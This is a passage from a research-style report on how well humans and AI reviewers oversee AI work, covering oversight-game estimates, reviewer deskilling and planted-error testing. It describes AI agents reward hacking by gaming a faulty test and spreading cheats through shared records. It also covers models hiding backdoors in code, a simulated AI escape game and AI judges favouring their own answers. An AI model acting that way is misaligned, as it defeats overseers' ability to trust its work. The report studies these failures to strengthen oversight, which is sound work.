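General ability doesn't translate directly into skill at a particular game, so the researchers fitted a line relating the two for each side. From those lines they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system with a 400-point lead in general ability:

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
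| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault that the other model hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate's figure looks much better than it is, because a judge guessing at random would succeed half the time. The trends behind the estimates are more informative. Judges did better in debates as they became more capable, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models more often produced a backdoor that worked, though they were no better at hiding it.

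These estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a still stronger one. Suppose overseer and opponent gain equally from ability, and the overseer has a 400-point advantage when the two are equally capable. A single overseer would succeed 50% of the time against a system with a 400-point lead. With two steps of 200 points, each step would succeed 76% of the time, and both would succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, overall success would fall to 52%, because there are more chances to fail.

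The games used models from 2025 or earlier that were following instructions to deceive, and no people took part, so the percentages are poor forecasts of how human reviewers would do. But a person's ability stays roughly fixed as AI systems improve, so reviewers will keep falling further behind unless the help they get improves too.

### When another AI reviewer adds evidence

Each of these methods relies on one AI system to notice what another got wrong. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors independently, 1% of errors escape both. If they have the same blind spots, up to 10% do. When both have the same miss rate m, and ρ is the correlation between their misses,

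share that escapes both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If two reviewers each appear to catch 90% of errors and their misses are independent, 1% of errors will get past both. A correlation of 0.3 between their misses raises that share to 3.7%, almost four times what an organisation would expect if it assumed independence. In the permission-prompt experiment, testers and auto mode also tended to miss the same dangerous commands.

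Checkers can share a blind spot because they lack the same information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an AI system that received three passages about building costs and replied that they didn't give the cost of adding a second floor, although one of them did. A judge that saw only the reply found no error in three attempts, but flagged the error once it could read the passages.

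Kumar and colleagues, who work for the company Hosho, found the same pattern with three judges, the most expensive of which cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. They scored each judge by averaging the share of faulty statements it flagged and the share of sound ones it left alone, so guessing would score 50%. The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source text and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it, so showing a cheap judge the source helped far more than paying for a more expensive one.

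An AI reviewer is therefore most useful when it brings evidence that the author and the other reviewers did not use. It could run the program, open the original file or search for the cited study. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes many such systems but reports uneven gains over ordinary AI judges. Its benchmarks mostly test which answer people prefer, so they may not reward a judge for finding missing facts.

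Models can also share biases. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which strong language models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time but tended to favour their own answers. They also favoured longer answers and were swayed by the order in which answers were presented. A model may therefore approve its own work, or that of a closely related model, too readily. This is also a risk in automated behavioural audits.

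Using different models on a panel of AI judges can make the panel more accurate. Carro and colleagues set up panels of seven AI judges, gave some of the judges false beliefs, and let each panel discuss a debate. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the judges were different models. When all seven were copies of one model, accuracy fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%, though that drop could be chance. Among the copies, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a false one. Their eventual agreement partly reflected pressure to conform, although it would have looked like confirmation.

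### Errors that spread through a team

Agents that work together see each other's output, which can make their errors even less independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents had to solve programming tasks in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. They were told not to write code just to pass that test, and to report the problem if they couldn't finish.

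When agents worked alone, 7% broke this rule. In teams that shared a record of past work, 94% of agents broke it after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat, so the results don't show how often cheating starts to spread in ordinary use.

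An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated themselves. At that rate, a rejected cheat would lead to about one more if three agents read it. A reviewer can therefore catch nearly every error while the number of errors keeps growing.

Warnings worked better if they came before the shared record marked the cheat as accepted. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% when the record already marked it as accepted. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests that future work try removing rejected cheats from the shared record. For human reviewers, deciding what counts as accepted therefore matters more than most checks on individual outputs.

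Teams can also fail without any agent cheating. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep average costs below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose what to sacrifice. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent split it among eight programmer agents.

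With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. In a test set with 28 sepsis patients, that means about 16 more missed cases. The gap was 35 or 36 points for the next two models and small for the other two. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a model's result on one task was a poor predictor of its result on the other.

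Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, and when they saw a problem outside their own part, they more often ignored it or left it to others. The single agent scored 24 points higher than teams, averaged over the models. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. An AI model labelled these behaviours knowing how each run had ended, which may have biased its labels. The explanation fitted less well on the news task.

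Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system, and neither did group chat. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any part of it. An organisation that splits work among many AI agents and human checkers may need the same arrangement, with a named person responsible for the whole.

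### Is imperfect help better than none?

Proponents of scalable oversight reply that people working without AI help also miss a great deal. McAleese and colleagues argue that typical people already cannot evaluate AI output consistently without help, and that models will keep improving while human intelligence will not. If, for example, unaided reviewers catch 40% of serious errors and aided reviewers catch 60%, the help is worth having even though aided reviewers still miss 40%.

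Whether it raises the hit rate depends on which errors the AI system finds. Suppose unaided reviewers catch 50% of errors. With an AI critic, they catch 90% of the errors it flags but only 20% of those it doesn't, because they stop looking elsewhere. If the critic flags a share f of errors, the aided hit rate is

0.9 × f + 0.2 × (1 − f)

| Type of error | Share the critic flags | Hit rate without help | Hit rate with help |
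|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70% | 50% | 69% |
| Unusual | 30% | 50% | 41% |

In this example, the critic does harm when it flags fewer than about 43% of errors. If most errors are routine and the serious ones are unusual, reviewers will catch more errors on average but miss more of the serious ones.

Existing experiments don't settle this question for serious errors. CriticGPT's test used fairly severe bugs, but in short pieces of code. Jain and colleagues counted every wrong sentence equally, and Carro and colleagues asked people to choose between two statements. A convincing test would plant serious errors in realistic work, randomly assign reviewers to work with or without help, and give both groups the same time. It would report how many errors reviewers caught, separately for those the AI system flagged and those it missed, along with false alarms. Researchers would also need to repeat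 the test after the reviewers had used the tool for several months.

Such a test would take a lot of reviewing time. Each group would need about 150 serious errors for the test to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 60% to 75%. If the insurance team planted one error in every 50 drafts, each group would have to review 7,500 drafts, which would take 375 hours at three minutes per draft. Planting errors more often would reduce the hours, but reviewers who see errors often are likely to catch a larger share of them than they would in their normal work.

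## Do reviewers lose the skills that review needs?

After four Polish clinics introduced an AI system, doctors working without it found fewer precancerous growths than before. Studies of doctors in Norway and Japan found no such decline. In another study, programmers who learned a new tool with AI help understood it less well than those who learned it without AI. Nearly all of this research tests people doing a task themselves, so it is weaker evidence about whether they can still review an AI system's work.

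### Bainbridge's argument

A reviewer can be attentive and have good AI help, and still know too little to judge the work. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how automation itself can cause this. The paper concerns industrial plants and aircraft, and its argument runs as follows:

1. Engineers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave people the rest.
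2. People now mostly watch the machine. They do the work themselves only when it fails.
3. Their skills fade from lack of use. They also stop building new knowledge, which comes from acting and seeing the result.
4. The machine tends to fail in unusual conditions, when an operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day.
5. A more reliable machine therefore gives people less practice for the harder cases that remain.

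Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. The need for training could go unnoticed in early systems because former manual operators ran them, but later generations of operators would not have the same skills.

*The oversight paradox*, a 2026 opinion article published by the World Economic Forum, applies the argument to AI. It holds that people stay competent to oversee an AI system through practice, and that the system takes this practice away. In its example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them may get worse at noticing what a draft has left out. The article adds that AI improves within months, so people have little time to adapt.

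The paradox depends on the claims that people lose skill when they stop doing the work and that they then catch a smaller share of errors. The article offers little evidence for the second claim. Bainbridge's operators also had to act within minutes, whereas a claims reviewer usually has time to look something up.

An organisation can lose skill in three ways:

- Experts' skills can fade. A claims handler who wrote replies for ten years, and has only approved drafts for the last three, may no longer notice a missing clause.
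- Novices may never acquire the skills. Someone who joined after the AI system may have approved thousands of drafts without ever working out a settlement from the file.
- The organisation can run out of people who can do the work unaided, even if nobody forgets anything. If 15% of a 20-person team leaves each year and every newcomer learns only with AI, about nine of the original members remain after five years and four after ten.

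### Colonoscopy without the AI system

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths. From then on, the system ran on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared the three months before its arrival with the three months after:

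| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, system off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, system on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). If adenomas were equally common in both periods, the doctors identified about a fifth fewer of the patients who had them. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

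The figures also give reason to question earlier trials of AI in colonoscopy. In the later period, doctors found adenomas more often with AI than without it, but they had found them even more often before AI was introduced. Each difference could be due to chance. But if AI does weaken unaided work, trials that compare colonoscopy with and without AI side by side will overstate its benefit, because the doctors in them have already got used to AI.

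The before-and-after design makes it hard to attribute the fall to AI. No group of doctors went without AI over the same months, so something else that changed could have caused it. One large change was that Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The same doctors did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, which was of similar length. They may have hurried, but the study has no record of how long they spent inspecting each bowel.

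Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which should lower detection, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know the reason for the examination for more than a third of patients. Detection fell furthest at the centres with the highest initial rates, as it would if those rates were partly due to luck, but such luck alone would not explain why it fell at all four.

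It is also unclear whether the doctors missed the most dangerous growths. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, although they were too rare for the study to rule out a substantial drop. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described it as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials. In a randomised trial, researchers could give AI to some doctors and not others, then compare how both groups perform without it.

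### Norway and Japan

Two other studies found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. Across 4,712 matched examinations, detection did not fall in the rooms without AI, and doctors who were good at finding adenomas at the start improved. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this reassuring, but noted that the research team included developers of the AI system.

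The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) interprets the same data less favourably. Compared with doctors using AI, those without it found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers, so AI may have drawn its users' attention to trivial growths. This objection concerns how doctors performed with AI and doesn't undermine the finding that their unaided detection held up.

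Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
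| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. The less experienced group might have improved anyway over the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases, which could hide some loss of skill. Three of its seven members also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

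The Norwegian and Polish results conflict less than they seem. Norway's figures for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to as low as about 23%, and the adjusted Polish figures with a fall as small as two or three percentage points. A true decline of three to five points would fit both, though the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The decline may therefore come from a habit of relying on AI that disappears once people stop using it. Such a habit would be easier for an organisation to reverse than lost knowledge, but reviewers who use AI every day would never get the break they need. The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the Polish result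 as a signal from a single study that needs further testing.

### Which skills pilots keep

Airlines have decades more experience of the problem. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls reasonably well, although only two ever practised with all the relevant systems off.

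The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that flying requires. Without the flight computer and its map, some lost track of where they were or what came next. The pilots missed five of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of almost 4,700 feet. When they flew by hand but the computer still handled navigation, their altitude errors on arrival averaged less than 1,000 feet, so the larger errors seem to come more from losing track of the plan than from clumsy handling.

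An older study by Mengelkoch and colleagues, which Casner and colleagues describe, found the same pattern in pilots who had not flown for four months. Reviewing an insurance claim or a program is almost entirely mental work, so the skills that faded fastest in pilots are the ones most like those reviewers use.

Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also did worse on the mental tasks. Casner and colleagues suggest that people may keep these skills if they supervise actively, for example by working out the aircraft's next descent for themselves and comparing it with the computer's answer. This would count against the simplest form of the paradox, since supervision would itself provide practice. But weaker pilots may be more likely to daydream, and the correlation fits both explanations.

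Manual flying skills can fade too. Haslbeck and Hörmann, in *Flying the Needles* (2016), had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance significantly better than total flying experience or time since flight school. A reviewer's long career may therefore be weak evidence that they can still do the work.

People may not notice that their skills have declined. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on all five fell below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate. If reviewers misjudge themselves in the same way, an organisation can't rely on them to report that they need practice.

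### Learning a new tool with AI

The pilots and most of the doctors had learned their work before they automated part of it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested what happens when people use AI while they are still learning. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

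The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, about 15% of the available marks, though the paper gives the gap as 17%. If scores followed a bell curve, about three quarters of the people without AI did better than the average person with it. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

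The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails, and narrowest on questions about reading code. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them to debug. The debugging gap is the study's most important result for oversight, because a reviewer of AI-written code has to find faults in it. However, Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown before the experiment, so the result needs to be replicated.

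How people used the assistant mattered a great deal. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns:

| How the programmer used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
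| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The top three patterns preserved learning, and two of them included AI-written code. People in all three groups made an effort to understand the material. The groups are tiny, however. People also chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener or more able to begin with. Researchers would have to assign people to approaches at random to find out whether the approach itself matters.

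The experiment lasted about an hour, so it can't show whether the gap would close after a month of using Trio at work. Its chat assistant was based on GPT-4o, an old model by late-2026 standards. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to weaken learning more than chat assistants do, because a programmer who hands over a whole task doesn't have to work out what to ask.

Companies are unlikely to see such an effect in their own data. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use show how people apply existing skills far better than they show whether newcomers are developing any. An experienced engineer and a novice can approve the same change in the same two minutes. According to the paper, usage data cover millions of people but don't measure learning, which experiments can measure only in small groups. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding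 learning on a large scale.

### Does the lost skill matter?

Some skills are no longer worth keeping. Few people need to do long division by hand, and Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because programmers can easily look up syntax. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, call the change "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer searches every frame for growths can concentrate on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. They think this becomes unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the skills people need when AI is unavailable or misleading.

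AI's help can also be worth more than the skill it replaces. A contributor to the Science Media Centre's expert reaction to the Polish study summed up this view as "who cares if more cancer is identified". *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at those that didn't, a gain of 4.9 points relative to the hospitals without AI. If AI adds 4.9 points when it is on, and the habit of using it subtracts six when it is off, patients still benefit overall if the system is on for more than 55% of examinations.

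In that calculation, human skill is a backup for when the machine is unavailable. But reviewers also need skill to catch the machine's mistakes, which can come without warning. For each skill, an organisation could test whether reviewers who are better at it unaided also catch more planted errors. If the two are unrelated, it can stop maintaining that skill.

Checking may also require different abilities from doing. Many good editors are not novelists, and a reviewer can compare a payment with a policy limit without knowing how to draft the letter. If so, people could learn to review by reviewing. The debugging result suggests otherwise for programmers, who seem to have learned to diagnose faults by struggling with their own. But Shen and Tamkin did not ask anyone to review finished AI-written code.

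There is less evidence about reviewers themselves. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support, but this may have been a momentary drop in effort rather than a loss of skill. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, raters working without help were more accurate in the later round. Reviewers may therefore improve with experience even when AI does much of the work, though comparing rounds can't establish the cause.

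A direct test would randomly assign newcomers to do the work by hand, to review AI output, or to split their time between the two. After six months, all of them would review the same outputs, some with planted errors. If those who had only reviewed caught as many errors as the others, Bainbridge's argument would be weak for that kind of work.

Doctors can also learn from AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on quality measures than those who trained conventionally. The study reviewed the records of only six doctors, so individual differences could easily explain the result. In Norway, the less experienced doctors' gain with AI did not clearly last. An editorial on the veterans' study, which Calafiore describes, warns that AI may hide trainees'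 weaknesses until they work without it. A trial that tests trainees without AI a year after they qualify would show whether they had learned the skills or had relied on AI to perform well.

### Practice without AI

Bainbridge suggested having operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Aviation has adopted much of this. According to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, the US Federal Aviation Administration expects airlines to have their pilots practise manual flying and actively supervise the automation. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* recounts that investigators of the 2009 Air France 447 crash listed a lack of training in manual handling at high altitude among the causes. *Flight rules for clinical AI* proposes that doctors should also consider a minimum amount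 of unaided practice.

The best evidence for this remedy is Haslbeck and Hörmann's finding that pilots who have practised recently fly better by hand. The finding is a correlation, but they selected pilots at random, which makes their sample more representative than a group of volunteers.

Some kinds of unaided work may not preserve reviewers' skills. After AI arrived, doctors in the Polish study still did nearly half of their examinations without it, far more practice than most employers would schedule, but their detection fell. If AI caused the fall, working unaided was not enough to prevent it. One possible reason is a lack of feedback. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't find out, and Bainbridge stressed that people build this kind of knowledge only when they learn whether their actions worked. Practice on old cases with known answers would supply that feedback.

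Occasional practice can add little to a reviewer's working time. Suppose reviewing an AI-drafted reply takes three minutes and handling a claim by hand takes 20. A reviewer who handles one claim in every 50 by hand spends 167 minutes on the batch instead of 150, or 11% more.

Getting people to practise without AI may be harder. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the programmers who were told to work without AI used it anyway, even after stricter instructions. By contrast, Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators switching the process to manual. Those operators already had a skill they valued, whereas people who have never worked unaided may see practice as an obstacle. An organisation may therefore have to set aside time for practice and turn the AI system off.

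### Judging first, and taking turns

A reviewer can also write down a decision before seeing the AI system's answer. This turns routine work into practice, and comparing the two answers afterwards gives some feedback. It should also reduce the influence of the agent's opinion, which swayed most of the analysts in Anthropic's trial. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say that such techniques might help restore critical thinking, but none of the colonoscopy, airline or programming studies tested whether they preserve skill over months. The closest evidence is that programmers who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors learned more than those who let AI do the work.

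Feedback based on the AI system's answers is only as accurate as the system. Suppose a reviewer is right 90% of the time and the system 97%, their mistakes are independent, and each case has two possible answers. They will disagree on about 12% of cases, and the system will be right in 78% of those. In the other 22%, a reviewer who trusts the system's answer will wrongly conclude that their own was a mistake. Some cases therefore need an answer from another source.

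Judging first also uses up much of the time that AI saves, and it doesn't suit every task. For example, a doctor can't inspect the bowel before the system does if both see the same live picture. Judging first makes most sense for a random sample of ordinary cases and for decisions where a mistake would be serious. Teaching people about AI's weaknesses is a poor substitute, since *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which wrong advice still misled doctors who had been trained in AI literacy.

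Rotation between doing and reviewing is the only remedy here that deals directly with all three losses. Experts stay in practice, newcomers learn the work itself, and the organisation always has people who can do it. If each member of a 20-person team spends one week in ten handling claims without AI, two are doing so at any time. The team loses a tenth of its reviewing time, but the claims handled during rotation partly offset this.

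Haslbeck and Hörmann recommend something similar for airlines, where pilots could switch more often between long-haul routes, which give them few landings, and short-haul routes, which give them many. They inferred this from the effect of recent practice and did not test it. An employer with several review teams could test rotation by introducing it in some of them, chosen at random, and seeding the same errors into every team's work before the change and a year later.

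## Which measurements separate efficient oversight from hollowed-out oversight?

The most useful measurement is the share of known errors that reviewers catch, which an organisation can find by planting errors in the material they review. Hours, approval rates and override rates can look the same whether reviewers catch most errors or hardly any. Other measurements help explain why reviewers miss errors and show whether anything changes when they object.

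### Why override rates cannot decide

The override rate counts both hits and false alarms. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, h the hit rate and a the false-alarm rate, then

override rate = ph + (1 − p)a

Suppose the insurance team starts with an error rate of 10%, a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Its override rate is 10% × 80% + 90% × 2% = 9.8%. A year later, the override rate has fallen to about 3.5%. Either a better model or worse reviewing could have caused the fall:

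| | Error rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Override rate | Escaped errors, as a share of all drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 10% | 80% | 2% | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| This year, with a better model | 2% | 80% | 2% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| This year, with worse reviewing | 10% | 17% | 2% | 3.5% | 8.3% |

About 20 times as many errors escape if the reviewing got worse than if the model got better, yet the override rates are almost identical. The approval rate adds no information because it is 100% minus the override rate. Review hours can fall in both cases, so they don't help either. Rechecking the rejected drafts wouldn't show the team which case it is in, since about 45% of the rejections would be justified with the better model and about 49% with the worse reviewing.

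*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) also argues that a high rate of outputs approved unchanged may reflect either a strong model or ceremonial review. It uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer can't in practice exercise independent judgement. The article is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common such arrangements are.

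The override rate becomes more useful once the team knows the error rate, for instance because experts have re-examined a random sample of drafts. Reviewers cannot have caught more errors than the total number of outputs they rejected, so

hit rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

With an override rate of 3.5% and an error rate of 10%, reviewers catch at most 35% of errors, so the team knows it has a problem. With the better model, the override rate is higher than the error rate, so the same calculation gives a limit above 100% and can't show whether reviewers are missing errors.

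In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) includes this comparison in a set of oversight indicators and argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. That argument is fair only if the person has checked enough outputs. If one output in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect reviewer who checks 100 outputs has about a 90% chance of finding no errors.

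### Planting known errors

To seed faults, someone on the insurance team changes an amount or deletes a condition in correct drafts, then mixes them into the ordinary queue without telling the reviewers which drafts were altered. With 200 planted errors, reviewers who catch 80% of errors would find about 160, and reviewers who catch 17% would find about 34. Chance would usually move either number by no more than about 11, so it is easy to tell a better model from worse reviewing.

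Detecting smaller changes requires more planted errors. The team would need about 290 in each period to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%. It would also have to withdraw every planted error, including those the reviewers approve, before any could reach a customer.

The team should count an error as caught only when the reviewer stops the output. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on code changes that looked plausible but were wrong. Anthropic's Haiku model, at a high effort setting, accepted 28 wrong changes, including 16 where it had named the defect in its review. The model may have treated the behaviour in question as outside the task's requirements, but the faulty code would still have gone through.

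Planting correct outputs as controls shows how often reviewers reject correct work. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) reports a test of checks on AI-written scientific code, using 65 planted defects and 69 harmless changes. Together, the checks stopped 64 of the defects. The several AI models tried as reviewers caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached them, and rejected between 0 and 40 of the harmless changes. Counting only the defects caught would have missed much of the difference between these models.

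Most objections to the harmless changes named real weaknesses in the code or its tests, so the false-alarm rates are partly a result of labelling those changes harmless. The researchers also used a language model to check the reasons for rejection. According to that check, 44 of the 46 defects rejected in review were rejected because of the planted fault, so few were caught by luck.

Automated checks need the same treatment. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), the person running the project recreated past failures to see whether the tests would catch them. One of the project's audits had stopped running, and no one had received an error message.

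### False bombs at the airport

Airports have used seeded faults for years. Software inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. When a screener flags a suspected threat, the software reveals whether it was artificial. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum.

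Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1.2 million of these projections, seen by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with their results on 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners who scored higher on the projections were more likely to find the real items. For a screener with a 79% chance of passing a covert test, a score one standard deviation higher would correspond to a chance of about 85%.

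The average hit rate in the covert tests was 79%, lower than on the projections. A score on planted faults can therefore help compare reviewers, or track the same reviewers over time, but still overstate how many real errors they catch. The study covers one airport, and bags are very different from insurance letters or code, but no study of AI output review has compared planted errors with real ones at a similar scale.

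Judging an individual takes a lot of planted faults. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest was noise. They recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the person. A standard formula gives the reliability of a test that is k times as long as one with reliability r:

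new reliability = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Dividing 200 planted errors among the insurance team's ten reviewers would give each of them 20, a fifth of the 100 that produced a reliability of 0.7 in the airport's figures. If those figures applied to the insurance team, reliability would be only 0.32. The team could estimate its overall hit rate well, but it should not use individual scores to decide who needs retraining. The planted-command study of coding agents had the same limit, since each tester saw only one dangerous command.

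Reliability at the airport also fell over time. As average hit rates rose towards and past 90%, screeners' scores became more alike, and by the last half-year it took 189 projections to reach a reliability of 0.7. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise images they had seen before. Buser and colleagues could not separate these two explanations, and they advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

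### When planted errors are too easy

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, either because the threat looked artificially placed or because no terrorist would hide it there. In one example, a gun lay on top of a small purse. They judged 65% of the images of loose items in a tray unrealistic, compared with 8% of the images of bags.

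Suppose 34% of the insurance team's planted errors were just as unrealistic and every reviewer caught all of those. Reviewers who catch 80% of real errors would score 87%, and reviewers who catch 17% would score 45%. The scores would still distinguish the two groups, but a manager who saw only the 45% might think reviewers caught nearly half of real errors, when they caught about one in six.

Testing with easy errors can also make AI reviewers look more reliable than they are. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude caught all five ordinary bugs planted in short programs in every review. The researchers then planted bugs that were wrong only by the conventions of a particular field, such as calculating an insurance premium with a fixed 365-day year instead of the actual number of days. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug. One program used the wrong method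 to estimate interest rates, and all five reviews raised a different concern and declared the program correct. Five programs per test are too few to give a reliable average, but an organisation that had planted only the ordinary bugs would have concluded that its AI reviewer missed nothing.

Planting many errors can also make reviewers more alert than usual. If the team added 200 faulty drafts to 4,000 ordinary ones, 2% of which already had errors, reviewers would see errors in 6.7% of drafts instead of 2%, and the measured hit rate would probably be too high. Planting the errors over a longer period reduces this effect but delays the result.

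Real errors that experts find in random samples make better templates for tests than invented errors do. Some failures need a different kind of test. Buser and colleagues point out that projected images only test how well screeners read X-rays, while covert tests can also cover hand searches. An insurer could similarly submit a fictional claim with a forged receipt and follow it through the whole process.

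The people who run such tests should also have little stake in the results. In 2016 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had found the pass rates from one of its covert-testing programmes unreliable. An independent contractor's tests of the same screeners' work suggested that the agency's own figures were too high. GAO also found that some airports had failed to report required test data between 2009 and 2014. If those airports had poor results, the missing data would have inflated the national average further.

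### Estimating errors from double review

Planting errors requires someone to invent them. Double review uses the overlap between two people's findings to estimate how many real errors there are. Biologists developed the method to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

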